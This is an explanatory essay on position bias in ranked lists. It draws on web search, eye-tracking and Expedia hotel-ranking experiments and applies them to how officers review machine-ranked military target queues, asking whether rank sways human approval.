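# Position bias in ranked lists and in machine-prioritized target queues

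## What position bias is and how rank can affect an approval

Position bias is the effect of an item's place in a list on whether people choose it, with the item's quality held fixed. Researchers have measured it in web search, hotel booking, news feeds and elections, where items at the top attract more clicks, bookings and votes than their quality explains. Military software now ranks target nominations, which are proposals to consider an object or person for attack. An officer works down the list, examining the imagery and intelligence behind each nomination before approving or rejecting it. This raises the question of whether a nomination's place on the list affects the officer's decision.

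Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the Maven Smart System, which the US military used in its 2026 campaign against Iran, can generate lists of targets and rank them by strategic importance. Human officers supposedly review every target before a strike order goes out, and the official defense of the software relies on that review. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas (2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth telling senators, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." If a target's rank can by itself affect whether an officer approves it, the ranking partly determines the decision before the officer opens the file.

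### Why a high approval rate at the top proves little

Suppose the records show that officers approved 90 percent of the nominations in the first ten places and 50 percent of those in the last ten. Either position bias or a good ranking could explain the difference. *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data* (2025) counts the Probability Ranking Principle among the foundations of information retrieval. Under this principle, the best ranker orders items by their probability of being relevant to the user. A ranker close to this standard puts better items first, so merit (how well an item meets the criteria on which people should choose or approve it) decreases down the list. If 90 percent of the nominations in the first ten places and 50 percent of those in the last ten deserve approval, a faultless officer who ignored rank would produce these records. A biased officer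 could produce the same records from a list in which 70 percent of nominations in every part deserved approval, by being too generous at the top and too strict or too hurried at the bottom.

The two cases can't be told apart from approval rates alone, because rank and merit are correlated. This is called confounding, and *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank* (2025) notes that it is especially strong when the ranker that produced the data was already good. Approval records therefore reveal less about position bias when the machine is better. Frequent approval of the top targets proves neither that the machine is accurate nor that the officers are rubber-stamping. The same problem came up early in web search. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked people's eyes and found many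 more clicks on the first result than on the second, although people looked at both about equally often.

Randomizing the order breaks the link between rank and merit. If chance decides whether a nomination appears at rank 1 or rank 30, the nominations at the two ranks have the same merit on average, so any systematic difference in approval must come from rank. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2018) describes how this works for search results. The experimenter takes the result the ranker placed first and, at random, either leaves it there or swaps it with the result at rank *k*. Expected relevance is the same in both conditions, so the ratio of the two click rates measures how much the lower position reduces clicks. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Unbiased Propensity Estimation* (2018) explains that shuffling the whole list measures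 this effect for every rank at once. The user gets a worse list while the experiment lasts, and in a target queue that could leave an urgent nomination waiting behind a trivial one.

### Three routes from rank to approval

Randomizing the order measures the total effect of rank but doesn't identify how rank produces that effect, which it can do in at least three ways.

Rank can change which nominations the officer looks at and how closely (the examination effect). For example, the officer may read the first file in full and only glance at the thirtieth. Rank can also change the verdict on a file the officer reads, because the officer takes a high place as evidence of merit (the trust effect). If time or resources run out partway down the list, rank determines which nominations the officer reaches at all (the cutoff effect).

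*Unifying Online and Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2020) combines all three effects in one model of clicks. It calls the cutoff effect "item-selection bias" and uses "position bias" only for the examination effect. *Causal Estimation of Position Bias in Recommender Systems Using Marketplace Instruments* (2022) uses "position bias" more broadly, for the whole discrepancy between how often people interact with an item and how relevant it is. The broader sense suits approvals better because it is usually unknown how rank affected an approval.

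For an item of merit *m* at rank *k*, the basic formula is

P(approval) = *r*(*k*) × *e*(*k*) × *a*(*m*, *k*)

Here *r*(*k*) is the chance that the officer reaches the item, *e*(*k*) the chance that the officer examines it if reached, and *a*(*m*, *k*) the chance of approval once examined. Without a trust effect, *a* depends on *m* alone. Oosterhuis and de Rijke fold *r* into *e*, treating the cutoff as a rank below which the chance of examination is zero. Keeping the two separate is useful for approvals because a longer shift may remove a cutoff without reducing inattention.

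This example uses invented numbers to show how the factors combine. It compares what happens at two ranks to nominations with an *m* of 0.6, meaning that 60 out of 100 are valid targets and 40 are not.

| | Rank 2 | Rank 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the officer reaches the nomination | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Chance of examination, if reached | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Chance of approval, once examined | 0.70 | 0.60 |
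| Chance of approval overall | 0.665 | 0.27 |

The same nomination is about two and a half times as likely to win approval at rank 2. The cutoff contributes a factor of 1.67 to this, examination 1.27 and trust 1.17. Randomly swapping nominations between the two ranks would measure the combined effect but not the three separate factors. Now suppose the machine ranks well, so the nominations it normally puts at rank 2 are better and have a 0.84 chance of approval once examined, instead of 0.70. The ordinary records would then show approval rates of 80 percent and 27 percent, a ratio of about three. Nobody could tell from those records that merit accounts for a factor of only 1.2 in that ratio.

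The examination effect makes missing clicks ambiguous. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a search user who did not click on a result may never have looked at it, or may have looked and not been interested. Analysts who know the chance of examination at each rank can correct for this by giving more weight to clicks from ranks that people seldom examine. The correction fails below a cutoff, where the chance of examination is zero and there are no clicks to reweight. Oosterhuis and de Rijke show that the order must then vary so that every relevant item sometimes appears above the cutoff.

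The trust effect is the one that can put an invalid target among the approved ones. *Approximated Doubly Robust Search Relevance Estimation* (2022) describes it through two error rates that change with rank, the chance of missing a relevant item and the chance of clicking one that is not relevant. Carried over to nominations,

*a*(*m*, *k*) = *m* × *h*(*k*) + (1 − *m*) × *f*(*k*)

where *h*(*k*) is the chance that the officer, having examined a valid target, approves it, and *f*(*k*) the chance that the officer approves an invalid one. Let the officer in the example make no mistakes at rank 30, so that *h* is 1 and *f* is 0. That gives the 0.60 in the table. At rank 2 the officer still approves every valid target but also lets through a quarter of the invalid ones, which gives 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.70. A difference of ten percentage points looks modest. It means that one in seven of the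 approvals at rank 2 is an approval of an invalid target.

An officer can reasonably give some weight to a nomination's high rank if the machine orders nominations by the probability that they are valid and uses evidence the officer cannot see. This argument is weaker if the officer already has the same evidence on the screen, because an officer who also relies on the rank counts that evidence twice. The argument fails if the machine ranks by something other than validity.

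There is one respect in which approvals depart from clicks altogether. Click models rule out a click on a result that the user has not examined. An officer can approve a nomination without examining it. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) relays the reporter Katrina Manson's account of an army artillery targeter who started out skeptical and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets came up, with little view of why the machine had flagged them. To allow for this, the formula needs a further term, *u*(*k*), for the chance of approval without examination:

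P(approval) = *r*(*k*) × [*e*(*k*) × *a*(*m*, *k*) + (1 − *e*(*k*)) × *u*(*k*)]

If the officer in the example approves nine in ten unexamined nominations, the chance of approval rises from 0.27 to about 0.41 at rank 30, but only from 0.665 to 0.71 at rank 2. The gap between the ranks narrows, but the review gets worse. Similar approval rates across a list therefore don't prove that the officer reviewed every rank with equal care.

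Reviewers can also examine a target more or less closely. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) repeats reports that some Israeli soldiers had only 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000. The figure is second-hand, but at that pace one person would need more than 200 hours to get through the list. A reviewer under such pressure can look less closely at each target or stop earlier in the list, and so replace one effect of rank with another.

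### Choosing one item and approving each

Most of the evidence on position bias comes from people who wanted one thing from a list, such as a web page, a hotel or a candidate. The officer's task is importantly different, since it requires a yes-or-no decision on each nomination in turn.

Someone who satisfices takes the first acceptable option they find instead of looking for the best. Such a person can show a steep position bias without trusting the ranking at all. Suppose each item has an even chance of being acceptable, independently of the other items and of its rank, and the person judges every item correctly. Working from the top, they will take the first item half the time, the second a quarter of the time and the third an eighth of the time. If the same person has to give a verdict on every item in the list, they will approve the item at each rank half the time.

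An effect found in choices may therefore not carry over to approvals, at least not at its measured size. An officer who must clear the whole queue cannot stop at the first acceptable item, but trust in the ranking, fatigue and the end of the shift can still make rank matter. Approvals also have no fixed total, unlike a single choice, where any gain for the top items is a loss for the rest. Trust in high ranks can therefore add approvals at the top without removing any lower down, which increases the total number of targets approved.

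The standard of judgment also differs between web search and target approval. Joachims and colleagues concluded that clicks are hard to read as absolute judgments of relevance but reasonably accurate as relative ones, as signs that a person preferred one result to another. Approval of a target has to be an absolute judgment, because looking better than the next target on the list does not justify a strike. *Revisiting the Examination Hypothesis with Query Specific Position Bias* (2010) found that even within web search, the size of the effect varies with the kind of information people are looking for. This is another reason to be cautious about applying a figure from a results page to a target queue.

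### Priority and validity

A target list can be in the right order and still contain targets that forces may not lawfully attack. Priority is how soon or urgently someone should deal with an item. A target is valid if the nomination identifies it correctly and forces may lawfully attack it. US military guidance quoted in *target development*, a Federation of American Scientists page, sets two conditions for validating a target, neither of which refers to other targets: the target's function must bear on the commander's objectives, and the target must meet the law of war.

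Much of what goes into a ranking has no bearing on whether a target is valid. A Pentagon official told MIT Technology Review that personnel could ask a generative AI system to rank a list of targets, considering factors such as the current location of aircraft. *Пентагон может использовать искусственный интеллект для выбора целей для атаки*, a Russian-language summary in Focus, adds that the official would neither confirm nor deny that the military works this way now. An aircraft's location is a sound reason to strike one target before another, but it is not evidence that a building is a command post.

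Strategic importance is a harder case because military value is legally relevant. The same US guidance treats incidental harm as lawful unless it is excessive in relation to the military advantage the attackers anticipate, so a target's value can help decide whether an attack is permissible. But rank compares a target with the others on the list, so it can change when the target's own value does not. If ten more important targets are added, every nomination below them drops ten places, while the case for or against each one stays the same. NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2016) treats the two questions separately. It requires every target to offer a definite military advantage. Under a separate rule, commanders choosing between targets that offer a similar advantage should take the one with the least risk of collateral damage. The United States entered a reservation to that wording.

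An officer may assume that a target ranked high for importance is also likely to be valid. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that current systems serve mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. But a target's apparent value can rest on a mistake. In February 2026, a US missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran. According to Klare, a preliminary military assessment found that American intelligence maps had failed to show that the building, once part of a military base, had become a school. Officials blamed human error and thought new technology an unlikely cause, so the strike is not evidence of a rank effect. Still, a machine that scored importance from those maps could have ranked the building high, and an officer could not have detected the error from its rank.

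In the formula, rank may properly affect *r*(*k*), the chance that an officer reaches a nomination in the time available. Military planners formalize this with the cut line, the point in a prioritized list below which they do not expect to attack targets with the resources they have. A valid target below the line goes unattacked for now, which may be a military disadvantage but involves no error about what the target is. Rank should not affect *h*(*k*) or *f*(*k*), so an officer who would reject a nomination at rank 300 should also reject it at rank 1 on the same evidence.

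## Web search experiments with swapped and reversed results

Search researchers have tested for position bias by showing web users the same results in a different order. If the clicks stay with the position when the results move, the order has influenced the choice. An officer reviewing a target queue would show the same bias by approving a nomination at rank 1 but rejecting it at rank 300 on the same evidence.

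### The Cornell eye-tracking experiment

Joachims and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind at Cornell University. They reported it in 2005, and Joachims, Granka and colleagues analyzed it at greater length in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (2007). In the first phase, 34 undergraduates answered ten questions using Google while an eye tracker, a camera that follows a person's gaze, recorded what they looked at. The recordings of 29 students were usable. Half of the questions required finding a particular web page, such as the homepage of Michael Jordan the statistician, and the other half required finding a fact, such as where New York's tallest mountain is.

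For the second phase, the researchers recruited 22 more students and randomly assigned each to one of three conditions. The normal condition showed Google's results in their original order, the swapped condition switched the first two results, and the reversed condition showed the whole page in reverse order, with Google's tenth result at the top. A server between the browser and Google made the changes, and when asked afterwards, no student had suspected anything. The eye tracker gave usable data for only 16 students, six in the normal condition and five in each of the others.

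To establish which results were better, five judges who had not taken part in the searches ranked the abstracts (the title, short extract and address that Google shows for each result). They saw the abstracts in random order, so Google's ranking could not sway them. When two judges each had a preference between two abstracts, they preferred the same one in 89.5 percent of cases in the first phase and 82.5 percent in the second.

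In the first phase, students looked less often at abstracts below the top two, and attention dropped again after the sixth result or so, where the screen ended and they had to scroll. On average they read from top to bottom, but they also jumped around a good deal. *Eyetracking in Online Search*, a review of this research by Granka, Feusner and Lorigo, reports that people viewed results strictly in rank order in only about a fifth of cases, although most of the jumps skipped just one result.

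The evidence on judgment comes from the clicks in the second phase. This table shows the number of results pages on which a student clicked only one of the top two results.

| Condition | Abstract the judges preferred | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | First | 19 | 1 |
| Normal | Second | 5 | 2 |
| Normal | Neither | 9 | 1 |
| Swapped | First | 15 | 1 |
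| Swapped | Second | 10 | 7 |
| Swapped | Neither | 11 | 3 |

Students chose the better abstract more often when it came first. In the swapped condition, they chose it 15 times out of 16 when it was first and 7 times out of 17 when it was second. The normal condition shows the same pattern. If position had no influence, a difference this large would arise by chance about three times in a thousand in each condition. The ties are perhaps the clearest evidence, since students chose the first abstract 20 times and the second 4 times when the judges considered the two equally good. Quality also had some influence, as students chose the second result much more often when it was the better one.

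Joachims and colleagues call this "trust bias". In 2005 they concluded that users place substantial trust in the search engine's ability to judge relevance. Two years later they concluded only that position influences clicks, and offered trust as a conjecture. This caution was justified, because students in the first phase had looked at the second abstract before only 57 percent of their clicks on the first result. The eye tracker missed some looks, but many of these students may have liked the first result and clicked on it without comparing it to others. That would produce a preference for the top result even in people with no opinion of Google.

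When the results were reversed, students looked further down the page, and the average position of a clicked result moved from 2.66 to 4.03. They also clicked less, 0.64 times per query instead of 0.80. So they responded to the poor results at the top even though they did not suspect manipulation. Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues (2007) report in *In Google we trust* that students scrutinized the degraded results more closely but still fell short of the normal success rate. This paper shares several authors with the other two and uses the same three conditions, so it probably shouldn't count as independent evidence.

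The second bias that Joachims and colleagues report is "quality bias", later renamed "quality-of-context bias", in which whether someone clicks on a result depends on how good the other results are. Their evidence is that students in the reversed condition clicked on less relevant results. The average clicked result ranked 2.10 in the normal condition and 2.45 in the reversed one, according to judges who ranked the best result 1. This is weak evidence for a separate bias, because reversing the page also moves the worst results to the top, so a preference for high positions would by itself lower the relevance of what people click. A cleaner test would keep one result in place and change the quality of its neighbors.

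If quality bias exists, it would lower the standard for approving targets across the whole list. An officer who has just rejected five poor nominations might find a mediocre sixth convincing, and shuffling the order would not remove this error.

### Reversed lists in Dublin and Germany

Keane, O'Brien and Smyth (2008), in *Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?*, tested 30 science undergraduates at University College Dublin. The students answered 16 questions about computer science using a copy of Google that they believed was real. The copy showed stored results in either normal or reversed order. Each student saw both kinds of list, so differences between students cannot explain any effect of order.

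The researchers recorded the first click on each list. Google's top result received 70 percent of first clicks when it was listed first and 10 percent when it was listed last. Google's tenth result received 2 percent in its usual place and 41 percent at the top. Someone who trusted the order blindly would have clicked on whichever result was listed first equally often in both conditions, and someone who checked every result would have chosen the best one even at the bottom of the page. The students fell between these extremes, and Keane and colleagues describe them as partially biased.

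The students could have recognized the better results. A separate group of 14 students ranked a sample of the results, shown in random order, and their average ranking agreed closely with Google's (*r*² = 0.91). This agreement also shows why clicking at the top is usually sensible. Reversing the list measures how much that habit worsens people's choices when a normally good ranking becomes bad without warning. A target queue would present a comparable case if the machine ranked well in one theater and badly after a move to another.

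Keane and colleagues doubt that trust explains their result, citing earlier work in which O'Brien and Keane found the same bias with plain text lists, where there was no search engine to trust. They favor satisficing as the explanation. The earlier work also found that a highly relevant result attracted more clicks when it came before many irrelevant results than when it came after fairly relevant ones. Satisficing would produce this pattern because some people would already have settled for a fairly relevant result. *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) also describes satisficing as a way to save mental effort, and suggests another possibility, that users take a high rank as a sign of a source's expertise.

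Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated the Cornell experiment a decade later with 25 German undergraduates, in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago* (2018). They kept the three conditions but wrote new questions and fixed the queries in advance, so everyone working on a question saw the same ten results. After each question, the students rated the relevance of every abstract and page from 0 to 100.

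The students again worked harder when results were reversed, spending an average of 37.6 seconds on a reversed page compared with 16.5 seconds on a normal one. This time the extra effort largely succeeded. Google's top result received about 80 percent of first clicks in its normal place, about 55 percent in second place and about 50 percent at the bottom. Position affected where the students looked more than relevance did, but relevance had a much stronger effect than position on what they clicked.

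The title attributes the difference to the passing of ten years, which the experiment can't establish. Most of the students were studying library and information science or related subjects, and Schultheiß and colleagues suggest that courses on web searching may have made them more discerning. The students also rated the relevance of the results themselves, which the researchers consider an advantage because it measures what each person thought relevant. But a student who has just chosen a result may rate it highly for that reason, which would make relevance look more influential than it was.

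### Seeing the best result and passing it over

*An Eye Tracking Study of the Effect of Target Rank on Web Search* (Guan and Cutrell, 2007) comes closer to separating the examination effect from the trust effect. Guan and Cutrell moved only the best result, placing it at position 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 or 8, and recorded whether people looked at it and whether they clicked on it. Eighteen people aged 18 to 50 gave usable data, each completing 12 tasks. The figures are percentages of participants.

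| Position of the best result | Finding a fact: looked | Finding a fact: clicked | Finding a page: looked | Finding a page: clicked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 | 89 | 100 | 78 |
| 2 | 94 | 33 | 89 | 83 |
| 4 | 89 | 17 | 72 | 39 |
| 5 | 44 | 17 | 56 | 33 |
| 7 | 39 | 6 | 56 | 33 |
| 8 | 22 | 0 | 56 | 22 |

Part of the decline is an examination effect. When the best result for a factual question was at position 8, only four of the 18 people looked at it. But at position 2, 17 people looked at the best result and only six clicked on it, and at position 4, 16 looked and three clicked, so examination can't explain the low number of clicks at those positions. Their looks weren't especially hasty either. People spent less time on the best result the lower it was, but that time fell at the same rate for both kinds of task, while clicks fell much faster for factual questions.

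Guan and Cutrell suspect that people trusted the ranking over their own sense of relevance. The difference between the tasks fits this explanation. The title and address are often enough to identify a particular homepage on the results page, but when someone wants a fact, the extract may not show whether the page contains it, so the rank can sway their choice. If target review works the same way, rank will have little effect on how reviewers judge a nomination with unmistakable imagery and more effect when the evidence is ambiguous, which is where independent human judgment is most needed. The experiment did not test this. Its participants could also go back after trying a wrong result, so deferring to the ranking delayed them by only a few seconds.

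### How far the small samples carry

The reordering experiments at Cornell, in Dublin and in Germany, together with Guan and Cutrell's, had fewer than 100 usable participants in total. In Guan and Cutrell's table, each person accounts for almost six percentage points. Six people, or 33 percent, clicked at position 2, with a rough 95 percent confidence interval of 16 to 56 percent. The Cornell significance tests have another weakness, because they treat each results page as a separate observation even though all the observations came from a handful of students.

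The direction of the effect is nevertheless well supported. Different teams, using different questions in three countries, all found that a good result loses clicks when it moves down the page. The size of the effect varied widely. Google's best result kept about 50 percent of first clicks at the bottom of the page in Germany but only 10 percent in Dublin, even though both groups were undergraduates doing similar work. This range can't support an estimate for military officers, who have different training and much more at stake. Randomized hotel rankings supply far larger samples, but they also record choices rather than judgments.

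Search pages have also changed. As in the Cornell study, the German experimenters removed advertisements and boxes of news or pictures, leaving ten plain links. A page that now opens with an AI-written answer gives the reader a different task, because the answer may make the links unnecessary. The old experiments are therefore a poor guide to web search today, but a plain list of items is still fairly similar to a work queue.

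### The cascade model

Laboratory studies can show where people look, but they are too small to settle which explanation of position bias fits ordinary use. In *An Experimental Comparison of Click Position-Bias Models*, Craswell, Zoeter and colleagues (2008) swapped neighboring results for some users of a live search engine and compared the clicks in the two orders. They then tested four hypotheses by measuring how well each predicted the clicks in one order from the clicks in the other.

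Let *m* stand for the chance that someone who examines a result clicks on it. The hypotheses are:

- Position has no influence, and a result attracts clicks at the rate *m* wherever it stands.
- Some users click blindly on high positions, while the rest judge each result by its merit.
- Attention declines with rank in the same way on every page, so that the chance of a click is *e*(*k*) × *m*, where *e*(*k*) is the chance of examination at rank *k*.
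- Users read down from the top and leave at the first result worth clicking.

The last is the cascade model. A user starts with the first result and clicks on it with probability *m*₁, which ends the search. With probability 1 − *m*₁ the user moves on to the second result and clicks on that with probability *m*₂. The third result gets a chance only if the user has rejected both of the others, and so on down the page:

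P(click at rank *k*) = (1 − *m*₁) × (1 − *m*₂) × … × (1 − *m*ₖ₋₁) × *m*ₖ

Suppose the first three results have merits of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4. The first receives 50 percent of users' clicks, the second 0.5 × 0.3, or 15 percent, and the third 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.4, or 14 percent. The third result gets fewer clicks than the second even though it is better. If the first two are replaced with poor results, each with a merit of 0.1, the third result's share rises to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4, or about 32 percent, with its merit and rank unchanged. Under the third hypothesis this rise couldn't happen, because users would be equally likely to examine rank 3 on every page.

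Craswell and colleagues found that the cascade model best explained position bias in the early ranks, and that neither blind clicking nor a simple decline in attention explained their data well. But the cascade model oversimplifies how people read results. It allows only one click and a strictly downward path, whereas most of the eye paths that Granka and colleagues describe were not linear, and the Cornell students had often glanced at the second result before clicking on the first.

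The better the cascade model fits web clicks, the less relevant those clicks are to target approvals, since approving one nomination does not end the review as a click ends the search in that model. Reviewers could still defer to the ranking, as Guan and Cutrell suspect searchers do.

### Correcting clicks for examination and trust

The third hypothesis did worse in that comparison, but it is still used, as the position-based model, because it makes correcting for position simple. It assumes that the chance of a click is the chance that the user examines the result multiplied by the result's merit, so dividing the click rate by the chance of examination gives the merit.

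Suppose 30 percent of users click on the result at rank 1, which everyone examines, and 20 percent click on the result at rank 3, which only half of them examine. The first result's merit is 0.30 / 1.0 = 0.30 and the third's is 0.20 / 0.5 = 0.40. The lower-ranked result is better, though it received a third fewer clicks. Counting each click at rank 3 twice, once for the person who clicked and once for a similar person who never looked, gives the same answer.

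Which result is better depends heavily on the estimated share of users who examine rank 3. If that share is 80 percent, the lower result's merit is 0.25 and the first result is better. The first result is better whenever the share is above two thirds. Randomly swapping results is one way to estimate the share.

Dividing by examination also assumes that everyone who clicks has judged the result correctly. Agarwal, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, dropped this assumption. Their model multiplies the chance of examination by the formula for the trust effect already given for nominations:

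P(click) = *e*(*k*) × [*m* × *h*(*k*) + (1 − *m*) × *f*(*k*)]

Here *h*(*k*) and *f*(*k*) are the chances of a click on an examined result that is relevant and on one that is not. Solving for merit gives

*m* = (P(click) / *e*(*k*) − *f*(*k*)) / (*h*(*k*) − *f*(*k*))

In the earlier example, the result at rank 1 had 30 percent of clicks. Suppose users always click on a relevant result at that rank but also click on 10 percent of irrelevant ones because they trust the ranking. The result's merit is then (0.30 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or about 0.22, instead of 0.30. If users make no such mistakes at rank 3, the merit of the result there stays at 0.40, and its lead over the result at rank 1 grows.

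Reweighting clicks by examination alone can't make this correction, because it treats every click as a sign of relevance. Agarwal, Wang and colleagues therefore added a step that uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a click at a given rank is on a relevant result. In the example, that probability is about 74 percent at rank 1, so each click there counts as 0.74 of a relevant result. On three datasets from personal search, in which people search their own material such as email, the method outperformed methods that corrected for examination alone.

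The model separates examination from trust more cleanly than click data can, because click rates depend only on the products *e* × *h* and *e* × *f*. Suppose one group of reviewers examines half the items at some rank, approving all the valid ones they examine and 20 percent of the invalid ones. A second group examines every item but approves only half of the valid ones and 10 percent of the invalid ones. Both groups approve 50 percent of all valid items and 10 percent of all invalid ones, so we can't tell from their decisions alone whether they are skipping items or misjudging them. An eye tracker could distinguish the two. For approval logs, a record of which files each officer opened, and for how long, would be a cruder substitute.

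## Randomized hotel rankings and social feeds

Hotel booking sites record both which hotels customers open and which they book, because customers have to open a hotel's page before they can book a room. In 2012 and 2013, the online travel agency Expedia showed some customers its hotels in random order, and it later released the data for a competition to improve its ranking algorithm. In *The Power of Rankings*, Ursu (2016) used the data to measure separately how position affects which hotels people open and which they book.

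### The Expedia experiment

The data cover 166,036 searches over eight months, with an average of 27 hotels on each list. About two thirds of the lists were in Expedia's default order, in which an algorithm ranked first the hotels that customers seemed most likely to click on or book. The other third, about 51,500 lists, were in random order. Expedia chose at random which kind of list a customer saw. Both kinds showed each hotel's price, star rating and review score, and clicking on a hotel opened a page with more pictures and guests' reviews.

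The table gives Ursu's estimates for the random lists, adjusted for price, star rating and other characteristics. Each figure is the difference, in percentage points, from hotels at position 21 or further down the list.

| Position | Chance of a click | Chance of a booking after a click |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | +6.17 | +0.01 |
| 6–10 | +2.70 | −0.12 |
| 11–15 | +1.38 | −0.14 |
| 16–20 | +0.79 | −0.20 |

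Customers clicked on only about 4 percent of the hotels on these lists, so an extra six percentage points for the top five is a large advantage. Bookings also became rarer further down the list, but among customers who had opened a hotel's page, about 7 percent booked, regardless of the hotel's position. None of the differences in the right-hand column is statistically distinguishable from zero. For the top five, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to +0.6 percentage points, so any booking advantage after the click was probably less than a tenth of the booking rate. The journal article that followed in 2018, also called *The Power of Rankings*, reports the same result, that rank affects what people open but not what they buy once they have opened it.

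In the default lists, hotels near the top received more clicks and more bookings per click. The random lists suggest that the top hotels received more bookings per click because they were better hotels, not because a high rank sways customers even after they have read the hotel's page. An analyst with only the default lists could mistake the effect of quality for an effect of rank. The same confounding makes ordinary approval records hard to interpret.

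Comparing the two sets of lists doesn't measure how much Expedia's algorithm increased bookings. About 8 percent of the random-order searches ended in a booking, compared with about 92 percent of the default-order ones, but Expedia deliberately oversampled searches that ended in a booking, and did so more for its own ranking. Ursu suggests it may have done this to hide the true booking rate. Expedia also left out every search without a click. Comparing positions within the random lists is safer, because there is no obvious reason this selection would favor one position over another.

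### Opaque offers and the $1.92 position effect

People might open the top hotels more often because lower ones take more effort to reach, which economists call a search cost. They might also infer from a high position that a hotel is good. To separate these explanations, Ursu used "opaque offers", advertisements for a discounted room in an unnamed hotel. These offers occupied positions 5, 11, 17 and 23 on most lists. An offer at position 5 pushed the next hotel down to position 6, but that hotel was still the fifth named hotel on the list. Customers who judge hotels by their order should think no less of it, so any loss of clicks should come from the added effort.

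The fifth hotel was about 1.8 percentage points less likely to receive a click when an offer pushed it down, or 2.1 points after adjusting for the hotel and the trip. Ursu concludes that rankings work through search costs rather than expectations. This evidence is weaker than the main result because the unadjusted difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, and because Expedia placed the offers according to availability rather than at random.

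The drop is also suspiciously large. Clicks fell by about 0.7 percentage points per position between positions 1–5 and positions 6–10, but the fifth hotel lost more than twice that by moving down one place. This may be chance, or the advertisement may have distracted customers or attracted clicks that the data do not record. Ursu considers it unlikely that these unrecorded clicks explain the drop, because it also appears in searches where customers clicked further down the list.

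The 2018 version of *The Power of Rankings* puts the average position effect at $1.92. This is the extra effort of opening a hotel one place lower, converted into dollars by comparing the influence of position with that of price. The estimate comes from a model in which customers weigh the effort of opening another page against the chance of finding something better.

Suppose a customer has found a hotel that is worth $100 to them after paying for the room. Another hotel is equally likely to be worth $80 or $120. Opening its page gives the customer an even chance of gaining $20, which is worth $10 on average. They will open it if this takes $9 worth of effort, but not if the hotel is one place lower and the effort rises to $10.92. If they open the page and the hotel is worth $120, they will book it, because they have already spent the effort. The effort of searching can therefore change which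 hotels people open without changing how they judge the ones they have opened.

The dollar figure is less certain than the pattern behind it. Ursu's 2016 dissertation gives an average of $2.64, with estimates from $0.84 to $5.09 for four destinations. The model also implies a basic cost of more than $127 for opening any hotel page, which Ursu attributes to limitations of the data, such as most customers clicking only once. Most earlier estimates of the position effect, from hotel data without random lists, were higher, reaching $35, as one would expect if they included some of the effect of a hotel's merit.

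### Expectations that survive randomization

Random order removes the link between position and merit, but customers who don't know the order is random may still expect the best hotels at the top. Fong, Natan and Pantle (2024), in *Consumer Inferences from Product Rankings*, argue that short experiments with an undisclosed random order therefore can't separate search costs from beliefs. They tested this in a laboratory, where participants repeatedly searched for a product with one visible attribute and one that they could see only at a cost.

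Some participants knew they were seeing the products in random order, so any preference for the top had to come from the effort of going further down the list. Others saw a random order without knowing it. A third group saw lists with generally better products at the top and could learn from experience that the ranking was useful.

Both effort and beliefs affected which products people opened, and beliefs accounted for a large part of the effect. In another experiment, Fong and colleagues gave participants a useful ranking and then switched to a random one without telling them. The participants initially kept their stronger preference for the top and took several rounds to adjust. Fong, Natan and Pantle acknowledge in *Online Appendix to Consumer Inferences from Product Rankings* that the setup was simpler than a real shop, where a product's visible attributes often give clues about its hidden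 ones.

Kaye (2023), in *The Personalization Paradox*, found evidence in Expedia data that position affects both search costs and customers' expectations about a hotel. Under the default ranking, a hotel's position was correlated with features that customers could see only after opening its page, so they had reason to use position as a clue to those features. A model that allowed for such expectations fit the data better than one in which position affected only search costs.

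These findings undermine Ursu's explanation but not the central result, because the beliefs affect whether people open a page, not how they judge it afterwards. Such beliefs do matter for a target queue, where an officer who expects little from the bottom of the list may skim the files there even if they take no effort to reach. Making the files easier to open would not help, and the officer could keep skimming them after the ranking has become unreliable.

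### Good hotels lose more clicks

Greminger (2021), in *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives*, reanalyzed the random lists to find which hotels benefit most from a higher position. Cheaper hotels gained more clicks and bookings from moving up than otherwise similar but more expensive ones. Hotels that were more attractive overall also tended to gain more. The analysis compares hotels within the same search, so differences between customers or destinations can't explain the result. It uses the same experiment as Ursu, so it is not an independent replication.

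Greminger explains the pattern with a model in which customers first see only a few hotels and must scroll to discover the rest. A bargain loses more clicks than a poor hotel when placed low in the list, because more of the customers who never scroll to it would have clicked. Suppose 90 percent of customers see position 1 and 30 percent see position 20. A hotel that appeals to 10 percent of those who see it will attract 9 percent of all customers at position 1 and 3 percent at position 20, a loss of six percentage points. A hotel that appeals to only 2 percent will drop from 1.8 to 0.6 percent, a loss of 1.2 points.

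Both hotels in this example lose two thirds of their clicks. Greminger measures position effects in percentage points, so the finding doesn't necessarily mean that good hotels lose a larger share of their clicks. But if the aim is to avoid missing good items, the absolute loss is what matters. In a target queue, inattention to the lower ranks would mostly cause officers to miss nominations that deserved approval. It would not cause them to approve more invalid targets unless they approved files without reading them.

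Greminger also simulated rankings designed to maximize revenue, bookings or customers' welfare. Each improved all three outcomes compared with random order, because hotels that customers like serve all three aims. Ranking targets by importance does not in itself place valid targets higher.

### Would opening every file remove the effect?

If rank affects only which files an officer opens, requiring the officer to open every file before deciding would remove the effect of rank, provided that the officer had time to reach the whole list. In the formula for approvals, the chance of examination, *e*(*k*), would then be the same at every rank. The chance of approval after examination would depend only on merit, as bookings seemed to in the random hotel lists.

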